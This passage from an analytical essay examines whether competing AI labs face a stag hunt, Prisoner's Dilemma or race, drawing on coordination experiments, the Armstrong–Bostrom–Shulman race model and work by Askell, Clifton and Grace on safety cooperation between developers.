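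The result is also less definite with more than two labs. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extended the method to any number of players and actions. They found that small errors still leave only one outcome, but that outcome may depend on the exact distribution of the errors.

### How people behave near the threshold

In an experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, two players each chose an effort from 110 to 170. Each received the lower of the two efforts, minus a cost for each unit of their own effort. For a player choosing between 110 and 170, the trust threshold equals the cost per unit. According to *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023), players coordinated well on 170 when the cost was 0.1, but chose 110 about half the time when it was 0.9.

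Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) provide the most systematic evidence in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*. They pooled eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with 970 participants, then ran their own at Brown University. In the main version, 70 students played fifteen rounds, each with a new partner and sixteen different stag hunts.

One of the sixteen games had a threshold of 2/3, the same as the running example, with payoffs *a* = 90, *b* = 10, *c* = 65 and *d* = 60. The share of students choosing stag fell from 44% in the first round to 10% in the last. Another game was identical except that a lone stag hunter got 40 instead of 10, which reduces exposure and lowers the threshold to 0.44. In that game, the share choosing stag rose from 73% to 84%.

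Lowering *c* from 65 to 25 while leaving *b* at 10 gives almost the same threshold, 0.43, but only 57% of students chose stag in the last round of that game. The share was above 90% in one session and below 20% in another. Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose stag, although more people choose it as the threshold falls.

The students also behaved differently when they played one game at a time. In a game with a threshold of 0.62, the share choosing stag fell to 20% among students who played sixteen games at once, but rose with experience to high levels in another group that played only that game. In the earlier experiments, where people also played a single game, the share choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90% in games where hare was risk-dominant or tied. In games with a threshold of 0.8, the share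 was higher when the same two people could expect to meet more often.

*When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of coordination experiments, describes an even more favourable result. Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio had groups of eight play 75 rounds of two-player stag hunts in which the safe payoff, and therefore the threshold, changed every round. When the threshold was above one half, participants chose the better but riskier action 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten. Devetag and Ortmann think it probably helped that participants knew they would keep meeting the same seven people.

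According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, experiments strongly support the global-games method. The students at Brown knew their payoffs exactly, so their choices don't test the method under the payoff uncertainty it assumes. Their choices suggest that labs with a threshold of 2/3 might or might not cooperate, and that the history between the labs could matter as much as the payoffs.

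### More than two labs

When several labs are involved, the simplest assumption is that a single racer spoils the result for everyone. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) contains a game of this kind. Low effort always yields 1. High effort yields 2 if everyone else also makes it and 1 if anyone does not, minus *c* in either case (*c* here is not the payoff from racing alone). The derivation is the same as before, except that *p* is now the probability that *all* the others join.

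Suppose a lab with a threshold of 2/3 has four rivals, and all four must take precautions for its own to be worthwhile. If their choices are independent and the lab has the same confidence *q* in each, the probability that all four join is *q*⁴. For *q*⁴ to exceed 2/3, the lab must be just over 90% confident in each rival. If it had only 2/3 confidence in each, the chance of all four joining would be about 20%. Improving one payoff by a point would lower the threshold to 1/2, but the lab would still need about 84% confidence in each rival.

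Labs are unlikely to choose independently. They read the same research, hire from the same pool and share many customers and regulators, so an accident or a new law could make all of them more careful at once. If the four rivals always acted alike, the lab would need only 67% confidence in each, as with a single rival. If they were equally likely to act alike or to choose independently, it would need about 84%. In the worst case, where one rival's precaution makes the others more likely to race, 92% confidence in each is still enough. Assuming independence is therefore close to the most pessimistic assumption.

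But shared beliefs can also make the labs fail together. Each rival faces the same calculation, so lab A has to consider both whether B means well and whether B is confident enough in C, D and E. A rumour that E is cutting its testing could lead B, C and D to race even if none of them wanted to. However closely the labs' choices are linked, the chance that all of them join can't be higher than the chance that the least trusted one does. A lab that is certain three rivals will join but only 60% confident in the fourth is still below its threshold.

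The requirement is much easier to meet if not every lab has to join. In this example, the four rivals again choose independently. Precaution is worth 4 to a lab if enough of them are careful and 0 if too few are, while racing is worth 3 and 2 respectively.

| Rivals that must join, out of four | Confidence needed in each |
|---|---|
| All four | 90% |
| At least three | 71% |
| At least two | 49% |
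| At least one | 24% |

How many other labs must join depends on what the lab fears. If it worries about losing customers, its closest competitor's decision may matter more than those of the other three combined. If it worries that somebody will release a catastrophic system, one lab that keeps racing may be enough to make cooperation among the rest pointless.

If the other labs' precautions are enough to protect everyone even when one lab races, each lab has a reason to be the one that races, because it would get both the protection and the lead. Its payoff from racing could then rise above 4, and the game would be closer to Chicken, where more confidence in the others makes a lab more likely to race. The lower figures in the table hold only if a lab still prefers to be careful when enough others are.

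### Experiments on group size

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 people played a *minimum-effort game*, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. They received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number.

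If everyone chose 7, each person got $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each got $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 got only $0.10. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when everyone else chose 7, so the only reason to choose one was doubt that the others would choose 7.

The groups played ten rounds, and in all seven sessions the minimum was 1 in every round after the third. In some sessions the experimenters then removed the penalty for choosing a number above the minimum, and people quickly moved to 7. When the penalty came back, most of these groups fell back to 1, because their success without it had not given them enough confidence to keep choosing high numbers.

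Pairs did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7 when the same two people stayed together, although pairs did not manage this when partners changed at random. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the fifth-round results from this experiment and later ones. The last column below applies the many-lab calculation to the original payoffs, assuming that each person chooses between 7 and 1, for which the threshold is 1/2, and that the others choose independently.

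| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 | Confidence needed in each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the decline happens between groups of two and groups of three. Five leading labs would fall between the groups of three, which sometimes succeeded, and the groups of six, none of which did. There were few groups of some sizes, but Devetag and Ortmann list several other experiments in which groups of 6 to 14 people also fell to the lowest effort.

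Weber got some large groups to cooperate by starting with two students and adding others until there were twelve. When newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round, and everyone knew this, several groups stayed above the minimum of 1, and at least one stayed at 7. None of the five groups that began with all twelve students stayed above 1, and neither did the groups whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results. For labs, this suggests starting with the two that trust each other most and letting others join once they can see a record of the results.

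In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) also got large groups to succeed, by letting people leave their group and letting groups merge. A lab can't leave its group, because it can't choose its competitors.

Devetag and Ortmann dispute the common view that these experiments show coordination failure is normal. In the studies they reviewed, people did better with more rounds, a lower cost of effort, fixed partners or a chance to communicate. They argue that most of these changes also make the experiments more realistic, and they conclude that failure is likely to be the exception both in the laboratory and outside it.

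### From students to companies

These experiments show that a group can end up with the outcome everyone likes least even when its members' interests don't conflict. But we can't infer from them how often labs would fail to coordinate, or whether labs face a stag hunt at all, because the experimenters chose the payoffs and told the participants what they were.

Devetag and Ortmann themselves complain that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether their results hold outside the laboratory and don't calibrate their games with real data. Results from small experiments may not even carry over to larger ones. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023), in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, studied a game about bank runs and found that when the better choice was risky enough, results from groups of ten didn't predict those from larger groups,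 which always settled on the worse outcome.

Some differences between students and companies favour the labs. A company usually decides as a team, and Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, reported better coordination when teams replaced individuals. Many people at the leading labs also knew one another. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, found that groups with closer social ties were more likely to reach the better outcomes in games like van Huyck's. They attribute this mainly to what the members expected of each other rather than to greater concern for each other's payoffs, so the finding is directly relevant to trust.

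Other differences make the labs' problem harder. A student who chose 7 and received ten cents knew at once that somebody had chosen 1, and could try again a few minutes later. A lab may not learn for months that a rival has skipped a safety test, if it learns at all, and by then it may have lost customers or staff that it can't win back. Weber asks why large firms manage to coordinate when large groups of students can't. The firms' success is weak evidence that five competing labs would manage it too, because a firm's managers can give its employees instructions and no one has that authority over the labs.

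## How the idea entered AI governance research, 2014 to 2020

Much of the early research on AI races builds on a model in which trust plays almost no part. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first true AI and worked out how much safety each would sacrifice to win. It was a short report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, and a journal version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. It described the situation as an arms race and a race to the bottom, but did not mention the Prisoner's Dilemma or the stag hunt.

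### A race with only one outcome

In the model, each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. What happens to everyone then depends only on the winner's level of safety. The AI is a success with probability *s*, and there is a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

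A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, a disaster hurts all the teams equally, as Bova, Müller and Harack point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains at most one point, while its capability may differ from a rival's by up to ten. If *μ* is 0.1, cutting safety slightly more than the others is nearly always enough to win.

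The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same *s*, so that each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. One team now considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

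- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*. The expected gain is *ε* × *es*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, and with enmity and *μ* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams and the same values, each chooses 1/5, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

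Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
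| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, and more teams increase it. (There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and with more teams it is less likely that a weak one wins.)

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that discovers a close rival behind it has a reason to cut its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might sometimes do better to keep their knowledge secret, but added in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

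Unlike a stag hunt, this model has only one equilibrium when nobody knows any team's capability. For the two teams in the first row of the table, best replies lead to a safety level of 0.5 from either extreme. If one team is completely safe, the other does best with a level of about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, and so on down to 0.5. If one team takes no precautions, the other does best with 0.33, the best reply to that is 0.44, and the levels climb to 0.5.

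So each team is more careful when its rival is more careful, as in a stag hunt. But each responds to a change in its rival's safety level with a smaller change in its own, and both end up at 0.5 whatever they believed at the start. Both would be better off with complete safety, which would give each an expected payoff of 1/2 instead of 1/4. Neither would stick to it, because even a team that fully trusts its rival gains by cutting its safety level to 0.82. This is much closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of two options. When *μ* is at least *en*, complete safety is the only equilibrium, and the teams don't need an agreement.

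The case in which every team knows all the capabilities comes nearer to a stag hunt. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 above the runner-up's, Armstrong and colleagues have the leader choose a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity, or 0.4. At that level the runner-up would rather lose than take the risks it needs to overtake. If the runner-up took no precautions at all, however, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.2 to keep its lead. In both situations neither team could gain by changing its level alone, and both teams prefer the safer one. The resemblance to a stag hunt is limited, though, because the runner-up loses the race either way and gains nothing by taking no precautions, whereas a hunter who chases the hare at least protects himself against going hungry.

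Armstrong and colleagues proposed reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They also thought that better coordination might allow agreements to move away from the equilibrium. Each team would then have a reason to break the agreement, unlike in a stag hunt.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Other models of an AI race do have two equilibria. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each of two teams can develop either safely or unsafely throughout. Two safe teams get 59 each, and a safe team gets 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team can get 121.6 against a safe team and 68 against another unsafe one, but it may lose everything, so its expected payoffs are lower than these figures.

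In the notation of the two-lab game, a 30% risk of losing everything gives a *T* of about 85, an *R* of 59, a *P* of about 48 and an *S* of 5.4, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At a 60% risk, *T* falls to about 49 and *P* to 27, so *R* is the highest payoff and the game is a stag hunt. This holds for any risk between about 52% and 92%. Above that, safe development is the only equilibrium. Whether a team sees the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt can therefore depend on how risky it thinks unsafe development is.

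*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar result for two firms that choose their speed of development continuously. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and holding back are equilibria. Faster progress in safety research favours holding back, but it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The 2013 model has no such middle range when capabilities are unknown, partly because a team can always reduce its precautions slightly more and gain a small advantage. Its single equilibrium is therefore only weak evidence that real labs could not assure one another. The model does show that developers can race towards a common disaster without being in a stag hunt.

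### Bostrom on races and collaboration

Bostrom summarised the model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the idea of a dangerous AI race to a much wider readership. He was most concerned about a project gaining what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Askell and colleagues). Losing a race for that prize would do great harm to the loser, who may have no later round in which to retaliate.

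But Bostrom also held that a race requires only the fear of being overtaken, so a project with no competitors could race if it did not know it was alone. His example was the atomic bomb, which the Allies probably built faster because they wrongly believed Germany might be close to having one. Better information would slow such a race, whereas in the formal model it usually makes the race more dangerous.

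Bostrom favoured collaboration between AI projects because he expected it to reduce haste, allow more investment in safety, make violent conflict less likely, help researchers share ideas about controlling a superintelligence, and spread the benefits more widely. But he thought difficulties with bargaining or enforcement might prevent a deal. Bargaining is the main problem in Chicken and enforcement is the main problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so his account resembles those games more than an assurance game. He described the danger as a race, and his case for collaboration does not depend on which game the projects are playing.

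### The worry about race talk

By 2018, some researchers were asking whether calling AI development a race was part of the problem. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of someone winning it. They feared that the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could increase the risk of conflict, so they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Armstrong and colleagues had thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions of their earlier model.

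Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about a race, but part of their argument, that talk of a race can help cause one, makes most sense in an assurance game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a lab races whatever it expects of its rival, so alarming headlines about the rival don't affect its choice. In the stag hunt with a trust threshold of 2/3, a lab that is 70% confident that its rival will take precautions takes them too, but if talk of a race lowers its confidence to 60%, it races. Rhetoric could also change the payoffs, for instance by persuading a government that losing would be a national humiliation, and that would do harm in any of the games.

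Bova and colleagues changed their own wording in response to the warning. They wrote that they could hardly avoid the word "race" when discussing the 2013 model, but they called the situation a competition in most other places.

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), also from the Future of Humanity Institute, helped to turn these concerns into a field of research. Dafoe divided the field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and ideal governance. He treated a race in which states or companies sacrifice safety for speed as one of the main sources of extreme risk, and he asked what would make such a race more likely and how the participants could avoid or escape it. His agenda is mainly a list of questions for others to investigate, and it left the structure of the race for them to work out.

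### The Foresight Institute's meeting

In 2018, researchers from several safety organisations and labs, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, discussed the same problem at a strategy meeting held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the safe development of new technologies. In a survey beforehand, 72% of respondents chose coordination on the way to AGI as the meeting's topic. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues based on the meeting, compares a possible AGI race with the nuclear arms race and the space race. Its main text mentions neither the Prisoner's Dilemma nor the stag hunt.

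The white paper predicted that an AGI race would be harder to manage than either of the earlier races. AI promises profits to private companies, which nuclear weapons do not, so more actors have a reason to join. Satellites can photograph enrichment plants and rocket sites, but it is hard to tell dangerous AI development from harmless work. The paper's view of the actors was more hopeful, based on a 2017 survey by Seth Baum that found 45 projects aiming to build AGI. Many of them were connected by collaborations or shared staff, which suggested a fairly cooperative field.

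Duettmann and colleagues cited Cave's work for the idea that calling AI a cooperative endeavour could motivate people to cooperate. They doubted that this alone would counteract the strong incentives to compete. They also described how talk of a race might escalate in military affairs. Experts on each side slightly sensationalise their translations of the other side's statements to gain attention, which provokes more exaggeration in reply.

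Their summary of the 2013 model is the part of the white paper closest to an assurance game. They wrote that the danger depends less on whether AI offers an overwhelming advantage to the first team than on whether the teams believe it does. They repeated the warning that evenly matched teams might cut more and more corners if they knew each other's capabilities in detail. But they judged that in practice the strongest effect of sharing information would probably be greater trust between the teams. Stuart Armstrong, one of the ten people who wrote the white paper, had helped to derive the 2013 model's opposite result.

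The two claims concern different information. A team that learns how *capable* a rival is can judge when a gamble would be worthwhile, while one that learns how *careful* a rival is may be reassured that its own precautions won't be wasted. The white paper does not draw this distinction, but it recommends measures that fit it, such as joint research and public commitments to safety. It also recommends starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to set a precedent for cooperation before the stakes rise. This resembles Weber's method of growing a cooperative group from two students who had already succeeded.

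Duettmann and colleagues suggested that civil society and researchers might establish safety norms and ostracise those who broke them, with official enforcement to follow later. But they thought social pressure alone was probably too weak for AGI, because people usually follow social norms when little is at stake, and with AGI there might be no chance to learn from mistakes.

### Why ordinary incentives might fail

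The 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues is the fullest argument from this period that companies might need one another's assurance. It starts from the question of why a company would need assurance at all, since most industries manage to sell reasonably safe products without it. Customers pay less for products they think are dangerous, courts make companies compensate the people they harm, and regulators set standards. A company that cares about its long-term profits should therefore invest in safety even if it has no interest in the public good. Askell and colleagues gave several reasons why these incentives might be too weak in AI:

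- **Customers can't judge the product.** People already can't evaluate aviation software for themselves, and neural networks are harder still to explain. Customers could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but some of those accidents might be irreversible.
- **Companies and regulators may not know either.** An overconfident company will invest too little in safety, and a regulator that can't measure the risk may be too strict or too lenient.
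- **Much of the harm falls on other people.** Biased software for deciding who should await trial in jail hurts the accused, not the court that bought it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to blame on one company. Others could be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and future generations can't sue.
- **Good regulation is difficult to write.** It takes technical knowledge that regulators often lack, companies can move to another country, and automated systems can do damage much faster than officials can respond. Bad regulation may even increase the danger.
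- **A sudden breakthrough could put a company out of reach.** If a company found itself a decade ahead of everyone else in cyber attack and defence, for example, neither its customers nor the courts might have much hold over it.

They assumed for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe it. They regarded this as a kind of worst case, because most other motives favour responsible development. They also warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling, a concern similar to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's about talk of an AI race.

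Competition then weakens the incentives further. A company that was certain to be first would invest in safety as far as the market, the courts and regulators made it worthwhile. Once it has rivals, time becomes more valuable. If one company cuts safety spending to go faster, it improves its expected ranking and lowers the others', which gives them a reason to cut as well. Askell and colleagues, who took this mechanism from Armstrong and colleagues, wrote that the cuts could continue until winning was barely worth anything. They added in a footnote that a company might even release a system it thought worse than no system at all, if it expected a rival's system to harm it more.

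Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers had together made the minimum level of safety acceptable. If that is right, AI companies' need for mutual assurance comes partly from weak outside incentives, and better laws could reduce it.

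Competition isn't always harmful in this way. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies, but the public benefits because they fail to solve it. The argument for cooperation therefore applies only where competition makes products more dangerous than both the public and the companies would like. Askell and colleagues regarded it as an open question whether AI development would have this problem, and how severe it would be.

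### Two games in one paper

Askell and colleagues described a single bad equilibrium, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of a collective action problem, since that definition also includes assurance games. The conflict probably arose because they combined two models. The passage on the single equilibrium directly follows their discussion of the 2013 race model, which does have a single bad equilibrium. A few pages later they replace the race with a table of two companies and two actions, and from then on each company's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate.

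The table leads to a different test for a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues wrote in a footnote that two companies have such a problem if neither can rationally cooperate given what it expects the other to do, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the two-lab stag hunt, the result of this test depends on how confident each lab is that the other will cooperate. With the same payoffs, the labs have a collective action problem if each is 60% confident, but not if each is 70% confident.

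Much of the rest of the paper also fits a stag hunt better than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Askell and colleagues wrote that companies would gain from being in "a better equilibrium", which implies that there is more than one. They also recommended raising trust until it meets each company's threshold, but in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma no amount of trust makes cooperation a company's best choice. Repeated interaction between the companies could explain the mismatch. Askell and colleagues cited the economist Paul Seabright for the point that repetition can make a Prisoner's Dilemma more like a stag hunt. The trust threshold would then apply to the companies' longer relationship, even though a single round of the race has only one equilibrium, a bad one.

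This interpretation makes the argument consistent, but Askell and colleagues did not state it explicitly. It affects what the companies should do, because reassurance alone can work only if a good equilibrium already exists.

### Four strategies for cooperation

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies. They believed each would help with at least one of their five factors and was unlikely to harm the others much.

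**Correcting false beliefs.** Some people wrongly think that developers can safely ignore the risks, or overestimate how much developers' interests conflict. Others care too much about being ahead of a rival and too little about how well they do in absolute terms. Askell and colleagues wanted developers to correct these mistakes publicly and to make their shared concerns common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about them, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. They thought this was particularly important between countries with different languages and cultures.

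Companies could share benchmarks and safety datasets, or work together on defences against synthetic media and on ways to prove that a system will behave as intended. Solving a safety problem makes it easier for every company to take precautions, and companies that work together also learn what the others are doing. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that explicit collaboration of this kind was still limited in 2019. Research is often hard to separate from product plans, and companies have to comply with competition law.

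A company can open its development to oversight by explaining its release decisions, admitting visitors to its laboratory or paying outsiders to find faults in its systems. Askell and colleagues preferred companies to open up gradually and in turn, so that each has little to gain by betraying the others at any one step. They did not want complete openness, since some code and data are private or easy to misuse.

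Praise and criticism, customers' choices, government money and legal penalties can all strengthen the incentive to take precautions. Askell and colleagues also suggested giving responsible developers early access to the newest computing power, an incentive specific to AI.

Correcting beliefs and opening up to oversight would work best in a stag hunt, because they mostly give a lab reasons to expect that others will be careful. Rewards and penalties can also help in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they are large enough to change which action is better. Joint research does some of each, building expectations of care and changing the rewards. The list is therefore a reasonable hedge for people who did not know which game the companies were in, but it gives little guidance on which strategy should come first, or how large a reward or how much openness would be enough. Askell and colleagues called their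 analysis the beginning of a research programme and suggested studying how the problem changes with the number and kind of developers.

### Who called it a stag hunt

Clifton published a stag hunt with its full payoffs in January 2020, alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In his version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The trust threshold is one half, so neither equilibrium is less risky than the other. Clifton worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing catastrophic conflict, and his players were advanced AI systems or the people using them, not companies deciding how much testing to do.

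The stag hunt also has a small role in his agenda. He used all three games to illustrate how cooperation can fail, but warned that simple games are inadequate models of many real interactions, in which the parties have private information, negotiate over long periods and can partly monitor each other. He called the arms race one of the most prominent examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The rest of the agenda deals more with threats, bargaining and commitments.

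At least three works had explicitly used the label "stag hunt" by the end of 2020. Aldana applied it in 2018 to the United States and China, but with payoffs that made the game Harmony. Askell and colleagues wrote about companies but mentioned the stag hunt only in footnotes, and Clifton applied it to AI systems and their users. There may well have been others, particularly in forum posts and student papers, so these three don't establish how rare the label was. None of the three analyzes AI labs as players in a stag hunt at length. "Race" was the more common term, including in formal work such as *To regulate or not*, an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy more successful rivals.

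All three drew on older work in the social sciences. Clifton pointed to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who discussed each of the classic dilemmas in his 1978 work on why states that want only security may still threaten one another. Askell and colleagues cited the international relations scholar Andrew Kydd when they wrote about trust thresholds. The assurance game thus reached AI governance largely as an explanation of mistrust between states, and researchers had only begun to ask whether it applied to companies.

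By 2026 the stag hunt label had become fairly routine. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats a race for capabilities as a Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A company could be in both games at once, competing to build the most capable system while waiting to see whether its rivals will test theirs properly. Askell and colleagues had a similar arrangement in mind when they said that companies could cooperate on safety and still compete in everything else. It works only if the two games can be kept separate, which is difficult when rivals can use the time a company spends on testing to get ahead.

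## Were the labs in an assurance game? The argument premise by premise

The claim that AI labs were in an assurance game before 2023 depends on five premises:

1. Every lab prefers a world in which all labs take precautions to one in which all of them race.
2. A lab whose rivals take precautions prefers to take them too.
3. A lab that takes precautions alone does worse than it would by racing with the rest.
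4. Each lab knows that the others have these preferences.
5. All the labs mean roughly the same thing by precaution.

In terms of payoffs, the first three premises are *R* > *P*, *R* > *T* and *P* > *S*. A lab that rejects premise 1 sees no benefit in an agreement. One that rejects only premise 2 is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one that rejects only premise 3 is in Harmony. Premises 4 and 5 matter because labs with stag-hunt payoffs may still race if they misjudge each other or disagree about what being careful involves.

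### Premise 1: a careful industry is better than a racing one

Askell and colleagues gave a good reason to accept this. If every company cuts its precautions, each is about as likely to win as before, but all of them are building riskier systems.

Microsoft's position on facial recognition fits the premise. In 2018 it called for regulation that would make companies invest in reducing the technology's risks. A company that asks for a rule that binds itself and its rivals presumably prefers everyone taking precautions to everyone racing, unless it hopes smaller rivals can't afford to comply. But a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also want such a rule, so Microsoft's request is not evidence for or against premise 2.

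The main objection is that some leaders thought the danger was small or remote. For them, caution by every lab would only have delayed profits and useful products. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes a more personal reason to dislike delay that she had heard in conversation. Someone who expects advanced AI to bring very long and healthy lives may feel that waiting is fine for future generations but could mean their own misses out.

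This objection is more serious when the precautions involve more delay. A leader who gives no thought to extinction can still want the whole industry to test its products, because an accident at one company may bring lawsuits and hostile laws for the rest. A halt of several years is much harder to justify without a belief in catastrophe. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. That is far from negligible, but the surveys covered researchers in general, not the people who set the labs' schedules.

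### Premise 2: a lab with careful rivals will be careful too

This premise is believable mainly because a lab exposes its own people to danger if it builds a dangerous system, and because it has less need to hurry when nobody is about to overtake it. Its staff may also object to building a dangerous system. Askell and colleagues noted that employees at technology companies had already shown how much they cared about the social effects of their work.

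But if most of the profit goes to whoever finishes first, a rival's caution is a chance to get ahead. This is a particular problem for companies because they can't lose more than they own. Askell and colleagues pointed out that this limit would lead them to give too little weight to the worst disasters. A lab run purely as an investment might therefore have far more to gain by winning than to lose in a catastrophe.

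The people who run a lab don't have that protection, since a global catastrophe would kill or ruin them too. So the premise is more plausible if a lab's leaders consider their own fate than if they decide on behalf of shareholders. Even then, they have to think that the danger outweighs the prize, and several writers have tried to work out how large the danger must be.

### How dangerous racing has to be

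Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. She was answering people who dismissed any attempt to slow AI down because they thought its developers were in an arms race. She compared three games in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology.

The first is an ordinary arms race. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. The lone builder gains 9, its victim loses 10, and two builders lose 1 each. Whatever the other does, each player does better by building, so a single round is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

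In the second game, which Grace called the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anybody builds, and each builder loses another 1. Neither player should build, even if the other does, so the game is Harmony.

The third game, the safety-or-suicide race, mixes the other two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed. Otherwise the players are back in the arms race. The expected payoffs are halfway between those of the first two games:

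| | Player B doesn't build | Player B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A doesn't build** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Player A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so this is a stag hunt. Grace noted that the game would become the arms race again if the chance of destruction were very low, and the suicide race if it were very high. With her payoffs, if the probability of disaster is *d*, a lone builder expects 9 − 20*d*, which falls below 0 when *d* passes 45%. Against a builder, building is worth −1 − 10*d* and not building is worth −10, so building is the better reply until *d* reaches 90%. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma below 45%, a stag hunt from 45% to 90%, and Harmony above that.

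These percentages, which look very high next to the surveys' 5–10%, depend on Grace's assumption that each player loses exactly as much in a disaster as a loser loses to a winner. She said that all her numbers were made up and that the real probabilities would be different. She wanted to show that even simple models don't make it obvious that AI developers are in an arms race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay posted on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, uses variables for the payoffs instead of fixed numbers. Winning the race with an AI that the winner can control is worth *W*, losing to such an AI is worth −*W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*D*. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A lone builder always wins, two builders are equally likely to win, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe.

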